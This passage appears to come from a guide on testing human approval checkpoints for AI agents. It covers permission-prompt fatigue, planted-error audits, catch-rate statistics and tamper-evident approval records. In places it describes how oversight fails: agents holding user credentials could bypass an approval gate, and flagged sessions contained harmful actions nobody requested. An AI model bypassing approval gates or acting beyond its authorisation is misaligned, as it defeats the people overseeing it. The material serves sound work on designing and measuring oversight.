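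These are all visual tasks, so their percentages should not be applied to analytic decisions. Some of the misses are also just hasty responses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of answering "absent" and do it too quickly. Reviewers can make the same slip with an approval button, so a checkpoint should let them undo an approval.

### What a 97% approval rate means

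Claude Code, the coding agent from the farming trial, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve them without reading them.

The figure alone can't show that. If 97% of the requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. In the notation used earlier, where $p$ is the share of decisions that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the approval rate is

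$$(1-p)(1-f) + p(1-c)$$

Very different reviewers can produce the same result. Each of these three invented reviewers sees 1,000 requests, of which 30 are errors.

| Reviewer | Errors rejected | Sound requests rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 97% | 100% |
| Middling | 15 of 30 | 15 of 970 | 97% | 50% |
| Useless | 0 of 30 | 30 of 970 | 97% | 0% |

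Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, but the difference could equally arise because plans give them more to disagree with, since a user can reject a good plan because they would rather do something else.

The steps users take to avoid permission prompts are better evidence that they are tired of being asked. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

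### The trial with dangerous commands

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran.) The automated check judged the same commands. The published figures are enough to fill in this table:

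| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937 (89.0%)** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' drop may be a selection effect, since people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts and may be over-represented among those who reached 50.

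The testers were working in a practice environment, where deleting a file would have done no harm, and developers protecting their own projects may look harder. Anthropic also had a product change to defend, and it gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the check. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. This check evidently doesn't block everything, because people get work done with it. At Gusto, one of the companies using it, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block. Even so, 13.6% is so low that permission prompts of this kind can't be much of a safeguard.

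### From commands to analytic decisions

The conditions that wore the testers down can easily arise at a checkpoint for analytic decisions. If the hospital's manager has to sign off on all 18 decisions in every analysis, she will see a long series of mostly sound requests that she can approve with a click.

The catch rate doesn't carry over to analytic decisions, where it could be higher or lower. A dangerous command often looks dangerous to a programmer who reads it, whereas "remove patients with missing severity scores" looks like routine cleaning. A reviewer could read every word of an analytic request and still approve an error. But a checkpoint that stops three times per analysis interrupts the reviewer far less often than a coding agent that asks for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and an approval card gives the reviewer much more information than the text of a command.

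The automated check's success carries over even less to analytic decisions. Anthropic aimed the check at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Dropping 400 rows from a working copy of the data is none of these, so the check would presumably let the hospital's error through. It also would not help with the choice between 30 days and 90, where neither option is dangerous and the risk is that the manager defers to the agent.

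A mistake in an analysis is often easier to reverse than the deletion of a database, which may be permanent. A team that discovers a bad data exclusion a week later can usually rerun the analysis, as long as nobody has acted on the result.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent causes more than temporary fatigue and that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent, a person needs to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. People keep these abilities by using them, but the agent takes over much of the work in which they would. As a result, people become less able to supervise the longer they do it.

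Routine approval could also affect the agents. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder.

In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. The hospital may be in the same position. An analyst who spent ten years cleaning patient data will probably wonder why a score is missing, but one who has only ever approved an agent's cleaning may not.

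The evidence is better for short-term inattention than for lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI differs from checking an AI's work, and a reviewer who recalculates results by hand may well keep her skills. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential one. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions. That difference makes adapting harder, but people may still adapt.

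They sort their remedies into six groups and recommend using several together:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view first, or say what evidence would change their mind |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about decisions that need judgement, and presents related ones together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks review times, rejections and requests for more evidence |
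| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long runs |
| Role design | Reviewers know the subject, don't benefit from approving and have no targets for output |

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people know about it. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the card open while she makes coffee.

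### The case for letting software decide

Another response to bad approvals is to stop asking for most of them. The trial supports this strongly, at least for commands. The check alone caught 937 of the dangerous commands, and adding the judgement of more than a thousand testers would have raised the total by only six, to 943. Software also doesn't get bored, and even Bainbridge, who wanted to protect the operator's role, thought an automatic alarm should watch for unlikely faults.

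Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm.

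For analytic decisions, the main reply is that software lacks the study's context. Yan and colleagues' automated checks cut an agent's errors in transforming data by more than two thirds but barely reduced its errors about which data to include. To catch the readmission error, a check would need the information that the clinic records severity scores after discharge. This objection weakens as organisations write more down. The nurse's knowledge would be more useful in the hospital's data guide than in a hundred separate approvals. If the guide gave the date of each score, a simple script could flag any exclusion based on information recorded after the patients were assigned.

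Someone also has to be responsible if the hospital cancels a useful service because of a bad analysis, and software can't be. But a person who approves without looking is only formally responsible. It would be more honest to hold someone responsible for the rules that the check applies and for the few decisions that go to a person, and to stop collecting signatures on the rest. Anthropic takes a similar approach and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

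So software should check whatever someone can state as a rule, such as whether a join duplicates patients or an exclusion affects the two groups unequally. People should get the decisions that depend on unwritten knowledge or on what the hospital wants to know.

### How people react when they see errors

A reviewer who sees the agent fail might start paying attention again. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing errors changes people's willingness to use an AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Participants were randomly assigned to see one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

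Anthis and colleagues found that the average bid was 27 cents after one failure in ten tries, 24 after three and 21 after five. People relied less on a tool that failed more, but the drop was only 6 cents. Someone who expected the same failure rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would value a try at 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted themselves as much as the tool.

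The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although Anthis and colleagues had expected the easy failures to put people off more. An agent that gets something simple wrong, such as a row count, may therefore alarm its reviewer no more than one that gets a difficult model wrong.

The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not how well they checked it, and participants learned of every failure. But a reviewer who never learns of an agent's silent errors has no reason to rely on it less. The hospital could list on each approval card the errors people later found in the agent's past decisions of that kind. No one has tested whether this would make reviewers check more carefully.

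### Remedies

No trials have tested remedies for routine approval of analytic decisions. The evidence comes from work on command prompts, visual search and automation, so it can suggest remedies to try but not how well they will work.

#### Fewer requests

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial suggests that people do better with fewer prompts. But even the early rate of 17% was poor, so reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself.

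Removing the right requests also helps reviewers because errors become more common among those that remain. Suppose 1,000 decisions include 10 errors, or 1%. If software clears 900 and lets one error through, the reviewer sees 100 decisions with nine errors, or 9%. In the search experiments, people missed fewer targets when targets were more common.

Planting known errors also raises the share of errors a reviewer sees. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that spreading the extra targets through the task works about as well as a burst.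 Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with feedback on the extra targets. Both methods helped them find more of the real targets without raising false alarms. In a second experiment, the benefit depended on how often the extra targets matched the real ones, so planting faulty joins probably wouldn't help a reviewer notice bad exclusions. Bainbridge also advised against artificially increasing a system's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors may be more useful for measuring a reviewer's attention than for restoring it.

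#### Ranking by consequence

Putting the most important decisions at the top, as the earlier ranking does, should direct attention to them. The closest evidence is *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried different rewards than when all rewards were equal. How often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than its reward. A label such as "this choice changes the conclusion" may therefore help, but it probably won't cancel out the effect of having seen a hundred sound requests in a row.

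#### Required edits or reasons

The evidence for forcing reviewers to do something before they approve is discouraging. A required edit could easily do harm, since sound plans got worse when He and colleagues merely allowed people to edit an agent's plans. A compulsory wait doesn't solve the problem either. Becker and colleagues report that rare targets remain harder to find than common ones when people have to wait before answering, and that showing people which parts of the display they haven't searched doesn't help.

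A written reason is better than a wait, but people can produce one without thinking, just as they can write down the numbers in Bainbridge's logs. The business users in Virk and Liu's study had to restate the AI's method in their own words and still missed most of its flaws. In the farming trial, most analysts' reasons repeated the agent's arguments. The best evidence for requiring an answer is still the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, whose forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. So the card should require an answer that the agent's text doesn't contain, such as when a patient gets a severity score. The reviewer can't copy that answer, and if they write "I don't know", the hospital knows to ask someone else.

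#### Changing reviewers

A second reviewer might catch errors that the first no longer notices. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence from visual search as mixed, with one study finding that a second reader reduces the problem of missed rare targets and another finding no such benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better at improving detection than double screening, in which two people read each scan. A second reviewer doubles the reviewing work, so adding one makes most sense for the decisions at the top of the ranking.

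A fresh reviewer can replace a tired one but has to catch up first. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who takes over halfway through an analysis needs similar time, or she will know less than the person she replaced.

Reviewers can also change tasks instead of places. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* cites earlier experiments showing that handing control back to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. Bainbridge likewise suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. At the hospital, the analyst who signs off the agent's work could prepare one dataset a month herself, from the raw files to the final table, before looking at how the agent did it.

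## Testing a checkpoint and recording its approvals

These remedies have not been tested on analytic decisions, so the hospital has to measure how well its own checkpoint works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats the effectiveness of any approval gate as an open question until the team using it has tested it.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to audit the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseers have had training and that there is a stop button, or can watch them work and see whether they override wrong outputs. The checklist is easier, but a checkpoint that catches no errors could still pass it.

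### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with a method called threat image projection. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

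*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. About 2.9% of bags contained a planted image, and the screeners knew that the airport was monitoring them. The researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores do reflect some real detection skill. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images.

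Some planted threat images are too easy to spot because they look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, where a terrorist would not leave a gun, and 8% when it was inside a bag.

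Test results also depend on who runs the test. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than they had when local staff did, apparently because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. Airports also turned off threat image projection on some new machines because of software problems, and in 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results from it. A hospital should therefore count the tests it runs as well as the errors its reviewers catch.

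In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe a precedent outside airports. American clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws in their agents' work and measure how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They say nobody has published such a test of human reviewers. Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands comes close, but its subjects were hired testers.

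### Planting errors in the hospital's analyses

Suppose the hospital belongs to a group of ten. Each hospital runs one analysis a week and stops it three times for approval, so the group's reviewers see 30 approval cards a week. The group could test them like this:

1. Someone outside the review team writes flawed versions of real decisions, covering every kind of decision that reaches a checkpoint.
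2. Two people who know the data and the methods judge each flawed version separately. The group uses only those that both call errors, since a disputed one may be a defensible option.
3. The group tells reviewers that tests occur and roughly how often, but not when.
4. On about one card in 20, chosen at random, the software shows a flawed version. The agent has run it in a separate copy of the analysis.
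5. As soon as the reviewer answers, the software reveals the test, deletes the copy and shows the real decision for approval.
6. Experts who haven't seen the reviewers' answers examine a random sample of the ordinary decisions to establish which were sound.
7. Before anyone uses a result, the software compares its data and code with the untouched originals and blocks the result if they differ in any way that nobody approved.

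The agent has to run the flawed version so that the card's counts and results match it. If they don't, a reviewer can spot the test without understanding the error, much as screeners can recognise a test from a badly placed gun. Using a separate copy also keeps any damage from spreading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a test that can change the production system becomes an incident.

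These planted errors would suit the readmission example:

| Kind of decision | Sound decision | Planted error | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Keep everyone in the group that the lots assigned | Leave out called patients who didn't answer the phone | It removes patients from one group only |
| Outcome definition | Count returns after discharge | Also count transfers between wards | A transferred patient hasn't left the hospital |
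| Joins | Match the lists by hospital stay | Match them by patient | One call can count for two stays |
| Transformations | Count 30 days from discharge | Count 30 days from admission | After a long stay, a quick return falls outside the period |
| Covariates | Adjust for age and ward | Also adjust for clinic visits after discharge | The calls may affect who attends |

All five are silent errors. The best source of new test errors is the list of errors that people have found in the agent's past work. The group also has to stop using errors that are too easy to catch. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the hit rate rose over four years, perhaps because screeners got better or because they had learned the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once the average hit rate nears 90%.

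Reviewers who know about the tests may try harder than usual, which is one reason Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection. Secret tests would avoid this only until a reviewer discovered one, and the group would then lose its reviewers' trust. Besides, if the tests continue permanently, the extra effort may too.

The group should also accurately report how often the agent is wrong. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check drafts of financial briefs, each with nine figures. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate, it let none through. People may react less sharply than this model did, but a hospital that advertises its agent as nearly perfect risks making them check less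 too.

### Working out the catch rate

In this invented example, reviewers have seen 400 cards after a little over 13 weeks, and 20 of those cards contained planted errors. The experts have examined 89 of the ordinary decisions and found real errors in nine and none in the other 80. A catch counts only if the reviewer identified what was wrong, because someone who rejects a card for a bad reason hasn't found the error.

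| | Caught or rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Sound decisions | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The catch rate is 9 of 20, or 45%, and the false alarm rate is 8 of 80, or 10%. With so few planted errors, the uncertainty is large. The Wilson interval is more reliable in small samples than the simpler formula used earlier for the readmission rates. For a catch rate $c$ measured on $n$ errors, it is

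$$\frac{c + \frac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n} + \frac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{k^2}{n}}$$

where $k$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $c = 0.45$ and $n = 20$, it runs from 26% to 66%. The interval for the false alarm rate runs from 5% to 19%.

That is precise enough to decide whether to keep the checkpoint. The earlier figures assumed that one decision in ten is wrong, an uncaught error wastes 40 hours, a review takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes two hours. With those figures, each review saves 1.8 − 0.25 − 0.18 = 1.37 hours on average. Even with a catch rate of 26% and a false alarm rate of 19%, it saves about 27 minutes.

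The estimate isn't precise enough for much else. Halving the width of its interval would take about 100 planted errors. With only four planted errors of each kind, the group also can't estimate the catch rate for any one kind precisely. If reviewers missed all four faulty joins, their true catch rate for joins could still be as high as 49%.

The test also yields too little data to grade individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 planted images per screener to tell good screeners from bad ones with a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job. A reviewer who sees 12 cards a month, one in 20 of them a test, would need almost 14 years to see 100 tests. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*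 (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends pooling data to get a large enough sample.

A single hospital that wanted a quick answer could put 20 errors and 80 sound decisions into a one-day session. The result would probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in routine work, where errors are rarer. The radiologists described earlier missed far fewer cancers in a session where cancer was common.

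The nine real errors provide a check on whether the planted ones were hard enough to catch. If reviewers had caught nearly half of the planted errors but only one of the real ones, the planted errors would probably have been too easy.

### Separating skill from strictness

A measure that combines the two rates can separate a reviewer's skill from a readiness to reject. The usual one is d-prime, from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every decision gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Errors look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, because some errors look fine and some sound decisions look odd. The reviewer rejects whatever looks worse than some personal threshold. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, d-prime is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

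$$d' = z(c) - z(f)$$

Here $f$ is the false alarm rate, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. For the hospital group,

$$d' = z(0.45) - z(0.10) = -0.13 - (-1.28) \approx 1.16$$

A reviewer who rejected errors and sound decisions equally often would score 0. With samples this small, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8.

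A stricter team might catch 14 of the 20 errors (70%) but reject 21 of the 80 sound decisions (26%). Its d-prime would also be 1.16. By this measure the two teams are equally good at telling errors from sound decisions, but the stricter team is more willing to reject decisions.

That conclusion depends on the two curves having the same width, which doesn't seem to hold for baggage screening. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 screeners to inspect bags normally and then to call more of them suspicious. Their d-prime fell, although their ability had presumably not changed. One likely reason is that some threats are obvious and others subtle, which makes the curve for threats wider. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure that allows for this:

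$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}} \times \left[z(c) - s \times z(f)\right]$$

They suggest setting $s$, the width of the curve for harmless bags relative to the curve for threats, to 0.5. The first team then scores 0.65 and the stricter team 1.07, so the stricter team looks clearly better. Analytic errors also vary in difficulty, but nobody has measured the right value of $s$ for them. The group should always publish the two rates and use d-prime mainly to compare teams with similar false alarm rates.

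### How many errors still get through

Each hospital in the group sends about 12 decisions a month to a reviewer. If one in ten is wrong, that is 1.2 errors a month. Reviewers catch 45% of them, or 0.54, and miss the other 0.66. At least one error gets through in about half of months, and about eight get through over a year.

A second reviewer who worked independently would miss 55% of the errors that the first one missed. Together they would catch

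$$1 - 0.55^2 \approx 0.70$$

or 70%, and about 0.36 errors a month would pass. The false alarm rate would rise from 10% to 19% if either person could reject a decision.

The gain is smaller if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as the spreadsheet experiments suggest. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching an easy error and a 10% chance of catching a hard one. One reviewer still catches 45% of all errors. Two catch 96% of the easy errors but only 19% of the hard ones, or 57.5% overall. The group can measure the overlap by showing some planted errors to two reviewers separately. If catching the hard errors requires knowledge of the clinic, replacing one of the statisticians with a nurse will help more than adding a third statistician.

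The group may eventually want to drop a checkpoint because the agent has improved. At these rates and costs, reviewing stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 2.5% of decisions are wrong. Lijo uses the standard rule that an auditor needs about $3/q$ decisions in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below $q$. For 2.5%, that is 120 decisions, all examined in depth. Approvals don't count towards the 120, since a reviewer who misses half of the errors will approve many wrong decisions.

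### Testing choices between defensible options

To measure how much people defer to the agent on these choices, the group has to randomise the agent's recommendation, as the farming trial did. Planted errors can't measure this, because they test whether people catch errors. The same is true of the measure Pistillo and colleagues propose, which is how often people override an agent's deliberately flawed proposals.

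An analysis might count returns within 30 days or within 90. For each of 40 cards, the software chooses at random, with equal probability, which period the agent recommends.

| The agent recommends | Reviewers who choose 30 days |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 90 days | 7 of 20 (35%) |

The recommendation moves choices by 75 − 35 = 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 68. An effect near zero would mean that reviewers choose for their own reasons, which could still be poor. Showing some cards without a recommendation would reveal what reviewers choose unprompted.

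This test needs different safeguards because a reviewer's choice here can take effect, so a random recommendation might determine what the hospital measures. The group should use the test only where it can report the result under both options, or on past analyses that nobody will act on again. It should also tell reviewers beforehand that some recommendations are random. That will probably make them more sceptical and lower the measured effect, but a hospital that secretly steered its staff would have trouble getting honest answers from them later.

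If the effect is large, the group can stop showing recommendations on these cards and repeat the test with a subtler cue, such as which option comes first or is labeled "current choice".

### What an approval record should contain

Six months later, someone may ask why the analysis kept the patients with no severity score. A log entry that reads "approved" won't help. In its audit guidance, ICO's *Human review*, the British data protection regulator recommends logging what reviewers decided, including when they overrode the system, and the considerations behind it. An analytic decision also depends on particular data and code, so its record needs more:

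| Part of the record | Entry in the readmission example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the 400 patients with no severity score |
| Alternatives shown | Remove them; keep them and estimate their scores |
| Agent's recommendation | None shown |
| Evidence seen | A saved copy of the card as it appeared, and a list of the links that the reviewer opened |
| Data and code | Fingerprints of the admissions file, the call list and the script |
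| Reviewer and time | A named nurse from the clinic, 3 March, 14:10 |
| Reason | "We record the score at the clinic visit, and frail patients often miss it." |
| What voids the approval | A change to the list of patients, to the way the clinic records scores, or to any code up to this step |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single cell produces a different hash, so anyone can check whether the file in use is the one the reviewer approved. The card needs a saved copy because a link to a live page may later show different numbers.

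The last row takes the most thought. The software should record which files and earlier decisions each approval depends on, and void the approval only when one of those changes. If every change voided every approval, reviewers would see the same card again whenever someone adjusted a chart, and would soon stop reading it. Some changes do have to void an approval, because otherwise the agent could get approval for one dataset and use it on another. For example, if the hospital adds 150 late discharges to the admissions file, the nurse's approval lapses, and the new card can begin with the counts that have changed.

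### Guarded Commits

A complete record doesn't stop an agent from going ahead without approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that requires this record before an agent can take an action that nobody can undo, such as merging code or publishing a translation. For the hospital, the equivalent is sending the result to the board.

1. When the process starts, a program called the transaction manager fixes which version of the approval rules applies and which earlier records count.
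2. The reviewer sees a fixed set of evidence and approves, edits or rejects the proposal.
3. The software adds the answer to a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The entry includes hashes of the evidence and of the exact item under review.
4. Another program, the commit adapter, holds the only password or key that can carry out the action. It first checks that the process passed through the required approval on the route it actually took, that the same rules still apply, and that the item hasn't changed since.
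5. If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action.

If the reviewer edits the item, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the edited version can be released. For the hospital, the item would have to be a bundle of the data, the code and the report. Otherwise someone could change the data without changing the approved report.

The adapter works only if the agent does not have the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code can typically access the user's own credentials when they run commands, so an agent could act directly and bypass the adapter.

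The experiments test parts of the design, but not the whole system in use. One used 999 artificial workflow plans, some with a missing approval, an approval of the wrong type or a route that bypassed the approval. The program that checks plans accepted all the valid ones and rejected all the faulty ones. Another experiment rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. Wherever the old data included the item under review, the rebuilt record reproduced the item's hash.

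The checking program handles the faults its designers thought of, and old cases contain enough information to build approval records. But none of the cases was a data analysis, and no live system used the design, so the experiments can't show how hard the design would be to bypass. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that a valid record doesn't show that the reviewer decided correctly.

They also tested whether software could reuse an earlier approval when the same situation came up again. In the writing data, this would have avoided 72% of reviews, but about 38% of the reused answers differed from the writer's actual decision. These differences weren't necessarily errors, since a writer may reasonably accept a suggestion one day and reject it the next. Still, they are a reason not to apply last week's approval of an exclusion to this week's patients, even if the two cards look alike.

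The hospital can test its checkpoint in an afternoon, on a copy of the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests checking that a rejection blocks every route to the action and that a modified action needs new approval. A tester could reject a decision and try to send the report anyway, then approve a decision, change one row of data and try to send the report without new approval.

### What a signature leaves open

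Even with such a gate, a signature shows only that a particular person approved a particular item. The record can prove that the counts for each group were on the screen, but not that the reviewer read or understood them.

Logging more of a reviewer's behaviour is of limited help, because someone who opens the right table, studies it for four minutes and draws the wrong conclusion leaves the same log as someone who draws the right one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked the actions and eye movements of 36 people as they oversaw an agent on programming tasks. Participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

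The written reason is weak evidence of independent judgement, as the farming trial showed, and a reviewer may not be in a position to judge independently at all. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally supervises a system without the practical capacity to do so. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need. A nurse may know that the exclusion is wrong but lack the authority to delay the board's report, and her signature wouldn't show that.

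A signature doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors or how much the agent's recommendation influences them. Planted errors and random recommendations can measure both, but only as averages over many decisions. The hospital could print those averages beside the signature. A board member who sees that the analysis was approved would then also see that reviewers at this checkpoint recently caught 9 of 20 planted errors and that the agent's recommendation shifted their choices by 40 points.
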